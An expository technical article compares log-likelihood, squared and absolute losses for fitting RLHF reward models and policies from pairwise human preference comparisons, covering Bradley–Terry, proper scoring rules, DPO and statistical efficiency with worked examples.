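# Log-likelihood, squared or absolute loss: how the choice of error measure shapes what is learned from preference comparisons

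## How do comparisons become a reward function or a policy?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system, most often a language model, on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it where they can recognise good behaviour but cannot write a formula for it, as with a helpful answer or a robot's backflip. Usually people pick the better of two responses to the same prompt. Developers then fit a reward model, a program that scores any response, so that its scores match those picks as closely as possible, and train the AI system to produce responses with high scores.

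A loss function measures the mismatch between scores and judgements as a number, which the fitting procedure makes as small as it can. The standard loss comes from maximum likelihood, the statistical method of choosing the model that makes the observed data most probable. Squared and absolute errors are the obvious alternatives, and they can lead to different scores from the same data.

### Why people compare instead of rating

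Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, made an early case for comparisons over ratings in *Optimizing with comparisons*, a post on Arbital, even though a rating seems to carry more information because it places a response on a scale, while a comparison only ranks two responses. When he imagined giving an action an approval score between 0 and 1, he found it very hard, because his sense of the action's worth depended on what the system was capable of and what else it could have done. He also argued that if training is to reward small improvements, the rater must give slightly different actions different scores and keep those scores extremely consistent across judgements. Noise in the scores passes into training, and comparing the actions directly would avoid it. He expected comparisons to help most early in training, when nearly all the outputs are bad.

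*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) tested that argument, which rested on introspection, with contractors. They watched pairs of one- to two-second clips from Atari games and simulated robots, and typically chose between them in three to five seconds. The researchers found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. In another test, a program replaced the humans and supplied either comparisons or the true total reward of each clip, and the researchers fitted those totals by mean squared error. Comparisons still worked much better on the robot tasks, so part of their advantage does not depend on how people judge. The rewards there probably varied too much in size to be good targets for regression. On Atari, where the researchers had clipped the rewards to little more than their sign, neither format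 won consistently.

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measures the human part more cleanly, by having the same 15 experts judge the same 150 Chinese paintings by both comparison and rating. Agreement between rankings, measured by Kendall's W on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. The experts made far more comparisons than ratings (45,900 against 3,750), but agreement was still higher for comparisons when the researchers equalised the counts. The comparisons gave only a ranking in arbitrary units, and the researchers needed the ratings on which experts agreed to tie that ranking to an absolute scale from 1 to 5.

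Comparisons are noisy. *SoliReward* (2025), a paper on reward models for video generation, points out that judges must break ties arbitrarily when two candidates are nearly equal, though it also criticizes rating scales as noisy at the boundary between adjacent grades. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their own comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 cases. They did so in 73.9% of cases where they had first called one response much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but it suggests treating a judgement as a random draw rather than a measurement.

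Ratings and comparisons are not interchangeable either. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators rated two responses side by side from 1 to 7. The resulting orderings were inconsistent with those from separately collected ratings in 58% of 500 comparisons. The paper attributes this to people attending to different qualities when they see both responses together. A developer who turns old ratings into comparisons may therefore get different preferences than side-by-side judgements would have shown.

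### From one judgement to a probability

Suppose a user asks a language model to explain to a child why the sky is blue, and the model writes two responses, A and B. A judge reads both and picks A. This adds one comparison to the dataset, with the label y = 1. If the judge had picked B, the label would be y = 0.

The preference probability q is the true chance that a randomly drawn judgement favours A. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) attributes the randomness to which person is asked, so q is the share of possible judges who would prefer A. The repeat test above suggests that the same person's judgement also varies from day to day. In either case, the data contain only draws of 0 or 1, not q itself.

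The reward model has to turn the two texts into a prediction of q. Developers commonly build it out of a language model. As Nathan Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they add a small linear layer that reads the network's internal state at the end of the response and outputs a single number, the score r. The reward gap is the difference between two scores:

Δ = r(A) − r(B)

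A gap can be any number, while a probability must lie between 0 and 1. The logistic function converts one into the other:

σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

A gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.5 that A is preferred, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, a gap of 2 gives 0.88 and a gap of about 4.6 gives 0.99. Each additional unit multiplies the odds in favour of A by e, about 2.72.

The assumption that q equals σ(Δ) is called the Bradley–Terry model, after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. In its original form, every item has a positive strength p, and A beats B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as e^r and dividing the numerator and denominator by e^(r(A)) gives σ(Δ). Elo ratings in chess use the same idea to predict how often one player will beat another from the difference in their points. The Bradley–Terry assumption is substantial because it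 requires that one number per response is enough to predict every comparison, and that the probability follows this particular curve.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores changes no prediction, even if the constant differs between prompts. A score of 3 on one prompt and 2 on another therefore can't be compared to determine which answer is better. The painting study lacked an absolute scale in the same way.

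Maximum likelihood now gives the standard loss in a few steps. The model assigned probability σ(Δ) to the judgement if A won and 1 − σ(Δ) if B won. For a whole dataset of independent judgements, these probabilities multiply. If the model gave three observed judgements probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, their likelihood is 0.432. Products of thousands of such factors are unwieldy, so one takes the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum and leaves the best model unchanged. A minus sign turns the thing to maximise into a thing to minimise. The result for one comparison is the log loss:

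−[ y log σ(Δ) + (1 − y) log(1 − σ(Δ)) ]

The loss for the three judgements adds up to 0.84. Many papers list the winner first, so y is always 1 and the formula reduces to −log σ(Δ), or equivalently log(1 + e^(−Δ)). Christiano and colleagues recorded a tie as half a win for each side, which means y = ½. The whole procedure is logistic regression on differences between scores, as the Stanford course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* notes.

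The label leaves out how strongly the judge preferred A. Lambert describes how Meta tried to keep that information when training its language model Llama 2. The developers subtracted a margin from the gap inside the log loss, using a larger margin for a stronger preference. They dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements.

### The other losses, and three meanings of "squared"

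"Squared loss" can mean three things in this literature, and they behave so differently that a claim about "squared loss" is nearly meaningless unless the reader knows which one is meant.

- **Squared loss on probabilities** is (σ(Δ) − y)², the squared difference between the predicted probability and the judgement. Forecasters call it the Brier score.
- **Squared loss on gaps** is (Δ − s)², where s is a fixed target, such as +1 if A won and −1 if B won. The logistic function does not appear in it.
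- **Squared loss on ratings** is (r(A) − v)², where v is a numerical rating that a person gave to A. It needs no second response.

Absolute loss has the same ambiguity. It can be |σ(Δ) − y|, |Δ − s| or |r(A) − v|.

The names used in published work can be confusing. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) lists a range of losses as functions of the gap Δ (winner minus loser). Its "squared loss" is (Δ − 1)², an error on the gap. It calls the squared loss on probabilities the "Savage loss" and writes it as 1 / (1 + e^Δ)², which equals (1 − σ(Δ))².

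Squared losses on gaps and on ratings can also start from the same data. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of fitting numerical ratings: matching each reward to its rating, or matching each reward gap to the difference between two ratings on the same prompt. Taking differences removes anything that shifts all ratings on a prompt equally, such as a rater marking every answer to an unpleasant question one point down. The earlier experiments reviewed in the paper gave mixed results on whether pairing helps when ratings are already available.

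To see how the losses differ, suppose the reward model gives A a 0.99 chance of winning, which corresponds to a reward gap of 4.60.

| Loss | The judge picks B | The judge picks A |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 4.61 | 0.01 |
| Squared loss on probabilities | 0.98 | 0.0001 |
| Absolute loss on probabilities | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Squared loss on gaps (targets ±1) | 31.3 | 12.9 |
| Absolute loss on gaps (targets ±1) | 5.60 | 3.60 |

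The losses on ratings have no row because nobody gave a rating. Multiplying a loss by a constant does not change which model minimises it, so the useful comparison between rows is how each loss grows, not its size. If the model raises its predicted probability of A from 0.99 to 0.999 and the judge still picks B, log loss rises from 4.61 to 6.91, and it has no upper limit. Squared and absolute loss on probabilities hardly change, because both are already close to their maximum of 1.

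In the right-hand column, squared loss on gaps is 12.9 even though the model scored the winner higher, because the gap of 4.60 overshoots the target of +1. A gap of 1 would mean a probability of only 0.73 on the logistic curve, but this loss does not use that curve, and its scores need not be log-odds. The losses differ in what they recover even from unlimited data.

When the winner is listed first, absolute loss on probabilities equals 1 − σ(Δ), so minimising it maximises the average probability that the model gives to the observed judgements. Maximum likelihood has a different objective because it takes the logarithm of each probability before averaging, a point Lambert makes in passing.

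### Two routes to a policy

A policy here is the language model treated as a rule that assigns a probability π(A) to each possible response A. The reference policy, π_ref, is the model before preference training. In the standard pipeline, it also generated the responses that people compared.

In the two-stage approach, developers fit the reward model and then train the policy with reinforcement learning. The policy produces responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy towards higher-scoring responses. Developers need such an algorithm because text consists of discrete tokens, so they cannot simply differentiate the score with respect to the policy's parameters. They have usually used proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

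The objective is not the score alone. Developers subtract a penalty for leaving the reference policy:

average score − β · KL(π, π_ref)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(π, π_ref) = average, over responses A that π writes, of log( π(A) / π_ref(A) )

The divergence is the average, over responses written by the new policy, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each response has become than it was under the reference policy. If every such response has become ten times as probable, the divergence is log 10, or about 2.3. If nothing has changed, it is zero. The measure is asymmetric because the average runs over what the new policy writes. A policy that gives up half of the reference policy's output and keeps the rest in proportion has a divergence of only log 2, about 0.69, while one that often writes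 things the reference policy almost never wrote has a large divergence. The number β sets how heavily the divergence is penalized.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) argue in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty is needed because it keeps the policy close to the kinds of response on which the reward model is accurate, and because it preserves variety by preventing the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

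This objective has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by e^(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. The odds between any two responses are therefore their odds under the reference policy times e^(Δ/β), where Δ is the difference in their rewards. Suppose two responses are equally probable under the reference policy and their rewards differ by 1. At β = 1, the new policy chooses the higher-reward response in 73% of the cases where it chooses one of the two. At β = 0.1, the odds in favour of that response are about 22,000 to 1. A modest error in the reward difference can therefore cause a very large error in behaviour when the penalty is weak (small β).

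The direct route runs the same solution backwards. Solving it for the score gives r(A) = β log( π(A) / π_ref(A) ) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term is a sum over every possible response and is expensive even to estimate, but it is the same for A and B, so it cancels in the gap:

Δ = β [ log( π(A) / π_ref(A) ) − log( π(B) / π_ref(B) ) ]

Rafailov and colleagues replace the difference between two scores in the log loss with this expression. The policy's own probabilities then serve as the reward model, so developers can fit the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model or sampling during training. Tang and colleagues observe that the same substitution works for any loss on the difference. Log loss gives DPO, and squared loss gives IPO.

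For a given loss, fitting a reward model and then using reinforcement learning provably has the same best policy as training the policy directly on the comparisons. The proof concerns the global minimum of the loss, which training on a finite dataset with a finite network may not reach. The two routes also use different data. In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores new responses from the policy as it changes, while the direct route uses only the pairs already in the dataset.

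## What does each loss recover from unlimited data?

Suppose a developer could show the two explanations of the blue sky, A and B, to an unlimited number of judges. The share who pick A would settle at the preference probability q. With no sampling error, any difference between the scores produced by two losses would have to come from the losses themselves.

The fit then minimises the expected loss, which is q times the loss when A wins plus 1 − q times the loss when B wins. We assume the reward model can give this pair any gap Δ, and write p for the predicted probability σ(Δ).

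### One pair, judged without end

With log loss, the expected loss is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

Its slope in p is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only where p = q. Inverting the logistic function turns that prediction into a gap of

Δ = log( q / (1 − q) )

This is the logarithm of the odds in favour of A, or log-odds for short.

With squared loss on probabilities, the expected loss is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Multiplying out and regrouping gives

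(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term does not depend on the model, so the best prediction is again p = q and the best reward gap is again the log-odds. With unlimited data on a single pair, maximum likelihood and the Brier score therefore give the same reward gap.

Squared loss on gaps, with targets of +1 and −1, leads somewhere else. Its expected value is q(Δ − 1)² + (1 − q)(Δ + 1)², which regroups as

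(Δ − (2q − 1))² + 4q(1 − q)

The minimum is at Δ = 2q − 1. That is simply the average of the targets, since squared error always pulls a prediction to the mean of what it has to match. (For the same reason, squared loss on ratings gives each response its mean rating.)

Absolute loss on probabilities has the expected value q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p, or

q + (1 − 2q)p

This is a straight line in p, with its lowest point at p = 1 if q is above ½ and at p = 0 if q is below ½. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a set of teaching notes, includes this result as an exercise. No finite gap gives a probability of exactly 1, so the fitted gap keeps growing for as long as training continues. Absolute loss on gaps has its minimum at a finite gap, +1 or −1, but it too depends only on which response the majority prefers, so a 51 to 49 split gives the same result as a 99 to 1 split.

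| Share of judges who prefer A | Gap under log loss or squared loss on probabilities | Gap under squared loss on gaps | Gap under absolute loss on probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.4 | grows without limit |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.8 | grows without limit |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.98 | grows without limit |

The log-odds more than double between the last two rows, while the linear gap rises by less than a quarter. At q = 0.999, the log-odds would be 6.91 and the linear gap 0.998. When preferences are nearly unanimous, log-odds therefore still separate responses clearly, whereas linear gaps hardly distinguish them.

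Every loss in the table gets the sign of the gap right, so a developer who only wants to know which of two responses most judges prefer can use any of them. Tang and colleagues connect this to a condition from classification theory that the convex losses they study must be decreasing where the gap is zero.

### The loss and the curve are separate choices

The two squared losses are the same loss with different curves for converting score gaps to probabilities. If the straight line p = (1 + Δ)/2 replaces the logistic curve, then (Δ − s)² becomes 4(p − y)², four times the Brier score. The entries 2.20 and 0.8 in the row for q = 0.9 both represent a probability of 90%, and they differ only because the curves do.

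Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, state that log loss recovers the true rewards if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, while squared loss on gaps recovers them if the preference probability is ½ plus half the difference in reward. They concede that the second, linear model is less realistic. For example, if 90% of judges prefer response A to B and 90% prefer B to C, the linear model gives two reward gaps of 0.8. These add up to 1.6, which would mean that 130% of judges prefer A to C. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds add up to 4.39, which means that 98.8% prefer A to C.

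Squared loss on gaps can only fit such data approximately. Suppose the Bradley–Terry model is true and judges see the three pairs equally often. The average targets are 0.8 for A over B, 0.8 for B over C and 0.976 for A over C, and no three scores can match them all. The best fit gives A, B and C scores of 0.59, 0 and −0.59. Adding C to the dataset therefore shrinks the fitted gap between A and B from 0.8 to 0.59, even though the judgments comparing A with B haven't changed.

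As Tang and colleagues point out, squared loss scores each response by its probability of beating a random response from the dataset, up to a constant, whatever form the preferences take. With targets of ±1, the scores are on twice that scale. In the example, A beats a random member of the trio 79.6% of the time, counting a match against itself as a tie, and B does so 50% of the time, so their scores differ by twice that gap, or 0.59. These scores depend on which responses are in the dataset, whereas log-odds do not as long as the Bradley–Terry model holds.

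In *DPO Unchained*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate the loss from the model of human choice much further. They prove that, in their generalisation of DPO, any valid pair of reward and loss functions is compatible with any choice model in a broad family that includes Bradley–Terry. A developer can therefore use log loss without assuming that human choices follow the logistic curve.

### Proper losses

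A loss is proper if predicting the true probability, whatever it is, gives the lowest expected loss. It is strictly proper if every other prediction gives a higher expected loss. The derivations above show that log loss and squared loss on probabilities are strictly proper and that absolute loss on probabilities is not proper.

The idea has a practical origin in weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried that forecasters were announcing whatever would score well instead of what they expected, and he wanted a score that gave them no reason to. In his example, it rained on three of ten occasions. In the units used here (his own figures are twice as large), a forecaster who says 30% every time scores 0.21, the q(1 − q) that no constant forecast can avoid. One who says 20% every time scores 0.22, and the extra 0.01 is the squared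 difference between 20% and 30%. Actual forecasts that varied from one occasion to the next did better than either, at about 0.095, because they picked out some of the rainy periods. Brier also warned that announcing only zeros and ones would not help a forecaster who lacked the skill to justify them.

Absolute loss encourages a forecaster to say that it will never rain, even when the chance of rain is 30%. If it rains on three of ten occasions, forecasting 30% every time gives an average loss of 0.42, while forecasting 0% every time gives 0.30.

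Leonard Savage worked out the general theory of such scores in 1971. The theory justifies treating the fitted p as an estimate of q, and Zhou and colleagues regard it as the core safeguard of reward learning.

The word "proper" also has a looser use. Agarwal and colleagues call a loss proper if its minimiser is some fixed function of q, which includes squared loss on gaps. Its minimiser is 2q − 1, so q can still be recovered. This isn't possible for every function of q. The minimiser of absolute loss on gaps also depends only on q, but it is +1 for every q above ½ and −1 for every q below it, so a value such as 0.7 can't be recovered from it.

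### The price of a wrong probability

The same prediction minimizes both log loss and the Brier score, but the two penalize other predictions differently. This difference matters when a model cannot make the best prediction for every pair and has to accept an error on one pair to reduce an error on another.

The excess loss is the expected loss of predicting p minus the expected loss of predicting the truth, q. For log loss it is

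q log( q / p ) + (1 − q) log( (1 − q) / (1 − p) )

This is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but between two distributions over who wins a comparison rather than over responses. For squared loss on probabilities, the excess is (q − p)², as in the regrouped formula.

For both the Brier score and log loss, the excess loss can be read from a graph of the lowest achievable expected loss against q. The graph is the arch q(1 − q) for the Brier score and a taller arch, the entropy, for log loss. If a tangent is drawn to the arch at p, the excess loss is the tangent's height above the arch at q. This kind of distance is called a Bregman divergence, and Zhou and colleagues cite the theorem that every proper loss has one. The entropy arch becomes vertical at 0 and 1, so a tangent drawn very near either end can be arbitrarily high above the rest of the arch.

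If one judge in a hundred prefers A and the model predicts one in ten thousand (q = 0.01, p = 0.0001), the excess log loss is about 0.036 and the excess squared loss is about 0.0001. An error of the same size in the middle of the scale (q = 0.5, p = 0.4901) gives the same excess squared loss, which depends only on the distance between p and q, but the excess log loss falls to about 0.0002, roughly 185 times less. If the prediction in the first case approached zero, the excess log loss would grow without limit, but the excess squared loss would never exceed 0.0001.

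An inequality named after the mathematician Mark Pinsker connects the two. For a comparison with two possible outcomes, and natural logarithms, it states that

excess log loss ≥ 2 (q − p)²

As p moves away from q, the excess log loss rises with slope |p − q| / (p(1 − p)). Since p(1 − p) is at most ¼, that slope is at least 4|p − q|, twice the slope of (q − p)². Both quantities are zero at p = q, so the excess log loss is always at least 2(q − p)².

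A log loss close to the best achievable guarantees accurate probabilities. If the excess is 0.02, the prediction is within 0.1 of the true probability. But a model can have a tiny excess Brier score and still have an enormous excess log loss. Log loss is therefore the stricter criterion, but almost all of the extra strictness concerns probabilities near 0 and 1, so it is useful only if those probabilities matter.

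### Which measure of accuracy?

Infinitely many losses are strictly proper, and statisticians have argued since the 1950s about which to use. Philosophers later joined them with a slightly different question, which was how far a person's credence (their degree of confidence in a claim) is from the truth.

The case for the logarithm began with Good's *Rational Decisions* (1992, reprinting a 1951 lecture), which suggested a method for encouraging people to make accurate probability estimates and connected it with information theory. McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* explains how such a connection works. A forecaster who gave rain a probability of ½ gains one bit of information on seeing it rain, because the probability of what happened has doubled, while one who gave it ¼ gains two bits. The logarithm measures how much a forecaster had left to learn from the outcome, which is less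 for those who knew more beforehand.

A more formal argument starts from locality, the requirement that a score depend only on the probability given to what happened. Shuford, Albert and Massengill proved in 1966 that the logarithm is the only proper score with this property, assuming the score is differentiable, and McCutcheon removes that assumption. The original proof defines f(x) as the loss when the forecast gave the actual outcome probability x. If honest forecasting is optimal, shifting a little forecast probability from one outcome to another must leave the expected loss unchanged to first order. If the two outcomes have true probabilities p₁ and p₂, this requires p₁f′(p₁) = p₂f′(p₂). With three or more outcomes, p₁ and p₂ can vary independently, so xf′(x) must be constant and f must be a multiple of log x.

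McCutcheon illustrates the case for locality by imagining someone who tosses a coin and then rolls a die only if the coin lands tails. Amy and Beatrice both give heads a probability of 0.7, but they disagree about the die. The coin lands heads, so nobody rolls the die. It is hard to see why Amy's opinion about the die should count against her, but it alone makes her Brier score slightly worse than Beatrice's (0.14 against 0.135, summing the squared errors over all three outcomes).

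But the argument depends on that third outcome. When a judge chooses between A and B, there are only two outcomes, so p₂ is always 1 − p₁. The condition then reduces to pf′(p) = (1 − p)f′(1 − p), which the Brier score's f(x) = (1 − x)² satisfies. In a single comparison, the Brier score is as local as the logarithm. The theorem would apply if judges picked the best of three or more responses.

Another of McCutcheon's arguments carries over better to comparisons. McCutcheon holds that a forecaster's inaccuracy over several independent events should depend on the probability given to all of them together. Two comparisons have four joint outcomes, which gives the argument the extra outcomes that a single comparison lacks. Suppose one reward model gave two observed judgements probabilities of 0.01 and 0.99, and another gave 0.2 to each. The second made the data about four times as probable (0.04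 against 0.0099), yet the first has the better total Brier score (0.98 against 1.28, where lower is better). For anyone who treats the two models as rival hypotheses about how judges choose, this is a good reason to compare them by log loss. The argument assumes that the judgements are independent, which is not a safe assumption when one person labels hundreds of pairs.

The economist Reinhard Selten argued the opposite in 1998. He derived the quadratic rule from a set of axioms, of which the decisive one was neutrality. It requires that if one of two theories is right, the expected loss added by using the other should not depend on which is right. The Brier score meets this requirement because (q − p)² is symmetric, but log loss does not. Under log loss, predicting 0.0001 when the truth is 0.01 adds 0.036 to the expected loss, while predicting 0.01 when the truth is 0.0001 adds about 0.009.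 Selten also complained that the logarithm makes it "an unforgivable sin" to give a very improbable event a probability of zero, and that the score can depend on the difference between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻¹⁰, which hardly anybody can judge.

McCutcheon defends the infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to an event that happens. If an event given a probability of one in a trillion happens, the loss is only about 40 bits, so a forecaster who avoids literal zeros is in little danger. A forecaster who does assign zero would accept any number of losing bets on the event, so an infinite penalty seems fair. This argument is convincing for a careful person making a few forecasts, but less so for a fitted model that reaches extreme probabilities by extrapolation.

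Philosophers came to these scores while looking for a reason why credences should obey the laws of probability. Joyce (2009), in *Accuracy and Coherence*, continues a project he began in 1998 to show that credences that break those laws are less accurate than some alternative however the world turns out. His distinction between estimating and guessing fits absolute loss rather well. A credence of ¼ is a fine estimate of whether the top card of a shuffled deck is a spade, because closeness counts in estimation. Only 0 and 1 make sense as guesses, and absolute loss rewards guessing.

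Absolute error can also favour credences that violate the probability axioms. *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein, 2017) gives the example of drawing one ball from an urn that holds a red, a green and a blue ball. A person with a credence of ⅓ in each colour has a total absolute error of 4/3 whichever ball is drawn. A person with a credence of 0 in every colour has a total error of only 1, and so counts as more accurate despite being certain that the ball will be none of the three colours. A reward model cannot make this particular mistake, because its probabilities for A and B always add up to 1, but absolute loss is still improper.

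Absolute error has been difficult to exclude on principle. In *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism I*, Leitgeb and Pettigrew (2009) argue that only quadratic measures spare a person certain dilemmas in trying to be accurate. Pettigrew himself objects, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences*, that this argument assumes Euclidean distance from the truth without giving a reason. With city-block distance instead, the same conditions single out absolute error. A later characterisation by Williams and Pettigrew replaces the distance assumption with a different requirement: if someone must give every claim in a set the same credence, the most accurate choice is the share of those claims that are true. Together with continuity and additivity, this yields all the strictly proper scores rather than a single one. Levinstein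 doubts that reflection on accuracy alone can justify even propriety.

### From a forecast to a reward

These writers all evaluate forecasts. A developer who fits a reward model predicts the judges' choices only as a means of getting something to maximise. Levinstein's approach adapts most easily to that aim because he derives the score from the forecast's purpose.

He begins with a decision. Given what it costs Alice to get wet and to carry an umbrella for nothing, she should take the umbrella if her credence in rain is above 2/5. Whether it is 0.5 or 0.9 makes no difference. If she does not yet know which decisions she will face, she can average her losses over every possible threshold t, with a weight m(t) for how likely and how costly a decision at that threshold is. A credence of p then costs her

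∫ₚ¹ (1 − t) m(t) dt if it rains, and ∫₀ᵖ t m(t) dt if it does not.

Mark Schervish proved that every such weighting produces a proper score, and that practically every proper score comes from some weighting. A constant weight gives the Brier score. The weight 1/(t(1 − t)), which is 4 at a threshold of ½ and about 101 at a threshold of 0.01, gives log loss. Levinstein uses fire insurance as an example of when log loss is appropriate, since a householder who puts the chance of a fire at 0.01 will pay far more for a policy than one who puts it at 0.0001. Even in this example, log loss gives too much weight to differences between very small chances, because people behave the same way whether they put the chance at 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁷.

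If a reward model only has to pick the better of two responses, the only threshold that matters is a preference probability of ½. Absolute loss is then sufficient, even though it is improper, because it recovers the majority preference. (Whether it is more robust to wrong labels is a separate question.) If a system should answer a question only when at least 99 in 100 judges would prefer the answer to a refusal, the threshold is 0.99, and log loss makes sense because it gives more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1.

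Unlike a threshold decision, maximising an average reward depends on the scale of the scores, even when every probability is exactly right. Suppose that on half the prompts, 99% of judges prefer one policy's responses to a baseline's, and on the other half the policy only matches the baseline. On every prompt, 90% of judges prefer a second policy's responses to the baseline's. With log-odds as the reward, the first policy averages 2.30 above the baseline and the second 2.20, so the first ranks higher. With linear gaps, the averages are 0.49 and 0.80, so the second ranks higher.

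Both reward models recovered q perfectly, so predictive accuracy gives no reason to prefer either one. Linear gaps are the right scale for a developer who wants the highest win rate against the baseline, which is 74.5% for the first policy and 90% for the second. Log-odds are the right scale if a response's Bradley–Terry score measures how much the response is worth, but fitting the judges' choices well is not evidence that it does.

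Neither scale measures how much better a response is. For example, 99% of judges may prefer an answer with a typo corrected, while only 60% prefer a medical answer that avoids a dangerous mistake, because the rest do not notice the mistake. Log loss would give the typo correction a gap of 4.60 and the safer medical answer a gap of 0.41, while squared loss on gaps would give them 0.98 and 0.2. The labels record only how many judges preferred each response, so no choice of loss can recover how much better it was.

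The dispute over small probabilities does carry over. Predicting 0.0001 when the true probability is 0.01 barely changes the Brier score, but it moves the reward gap from −4.60 to −9.21. A policy trained with a penalty of β = 1, from a reference policy that writes A and B equally often, should choose A about once in every hundred times it writes one of the two. With the wrong gap, it chooses A about once in ten thousand. If the prediction were 0.01 and the truth 0.0001, and A were harmful, users would see A about a hundred times as often as they should. At β = 0.1 the policy would practically never write A in either case, so the error would be harmless. Selten's complaint also applies, since distinguishing one in a hundred from one in ten thousand takes hundreds of judgements on the same pair, and developers rarely have that many.

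## Which loss makes the best use of a limited number of comparisons?

Log loss and squared loss on probabilities give the same reward gaps when every pair has unlimited judgements. A real dataset may have only one judgement per pair, and then the two losses give different gaps. The better loss is the one whose gaps are usually closer to the true gaps.

Suppose that the Bradley–Terry model is true, though real preferences may not follow it, and that the reward model uses the same parameters for every pair. Because the parameters are shared, the loss determines how much each comparison counts in the fit. If each pair had its own freely fitted reward gap, log-likelihood and squared loss would both set the predicted probability to the observed share of judges who preferred A.

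### The variance of each estimate

In the simplest case, a response's score is a single parameter θ times the number of correct facts in it. If A contains x more correct facts than B, the reward gap is Δ = θx. Let p = σ(Δ), as before, and let w = p(1 − p). Then w is both the variance of a single judgement and the slope of the logistic curve at Δ. It is 0.25 when judges split evenly and about 0.01 when 99% of them agree.

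At the minimum of the log loss, its derivative over the dataset is zero:

Σ (y − p) x = 0

When θ rises by a small amount, each p rises by about wx times that amount. If the estimate θ̂ is close to the true θ, it follows that

θ̂ − θ ≈ Σ (y − p) x / Σ wx²

with p and w taken at the true θ. Each y − p has variance w, so the numerator has variance Σ wx². Dividing by the square of the denominator gives

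variance under log loss ≈ 1 / Σ wx²

The sum Σ wx² is the Fisher information, which measures how precisely the data determine a parameter. It is also the curvature of the log loss. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) shows that the second derivative of one comparison's log-likelihood with respect to the gap is −p(1 − p), whichever response won.

For squared loss on probabilities, the condition at the minimum is Σ (y − p) wx = 0, where the extra w comes from the slope of the logistic curve. The same steps, after dropping a term that averages to zero, give

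variance under squared loss ≈ Σ w³x² / (Σ w²x²)²

Statisticians call this the sandwich formula because, with multiple parameters, the noise matrix sits between two copies of the inverse curvature matrix.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, (Σ ab)² ≤ Σ a² · Σ b², settles which variance is smaller. Taking a = x√w and b = xw√w gives

(Σ w²x²)² ≤ Σ wx² · Σ w³x²

which rearranges to

1 / Σ wx² ≤ Σ w³x² / (Σ w²x²)²

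So log loss cannot do worse in large samples, and it ties only if w is the same for every pair that carries information about θ. The matrix version of the argument extends this to many parameters. No loss can give an unbiased estimate with a variance below the inverse Fisher information, which is the Cramér–Rao bound.

Least squares works best when all observations are equally noisy, but some judgements are noisier than others. Squared loss gives a near-certain comparison little weight because the predicted probability hardly moves there when θ changes. But the label also hardly varies there, so a small discrepancy is more informative. Log loss accounts for both effects, which cancel out.

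### A worked example

Let the true θ be 1, and let half of the n comparisons have a difference of 1 and half a difference of 4. Judges prefer the better response 73.1% of the time in the first group and 98.2% in the second, so w is 0.197 and 0.0177. Averaged over the comparisons, wx² is 0.2396, w²x² is 0.02182 and w³x² is 0.003844. The variances are then

- 1 / 0.2396n, or about 4.17/n, for log loss;
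- 0.003844 / (0.02182² n), or about 8.07/n, for squared loss on probabilities.

Squared loss is about 52% as efficient as log loss, so it needs nearly twice as many comparisons for the same precision. With 1,000 comparisons, the standard error is 0.065 for log loss and 0.090 for squared loss.

Most of the gap comes from the pairs with a difference of 4. They supply 59% of the Fisher information but make up only 11% of the sum Σ w²x² that determines θ under squared loss. Discarding those pairs and using log loss on the rest would give a variance of 10.17/n, not much worse than using squared loss on all the pairs.

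This is consistent with the common rule, found in the Stanford course and in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), that judgements are most informative near a 50–50 split. The rule concerns a judgement's information about the gap of its own pair, and that information equals w. Its information about the shared θ equals wx², because a larger difference in facts makes the gap more sensitive to θ. With θ = 1, wx² peaks at x ≈ 2.4, where about 92% of judges agree. A pair that splits evenly because x = 0 gives no information about θ.

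*Attention Limited Reward Learning* also calculates how much less information inattentive judges provide. If a judge responds to only a fraction β of the true reward gap, the maximum information per judgement is multiplied by β², so halving the judge's attention means about four times as many comparisons are needed.

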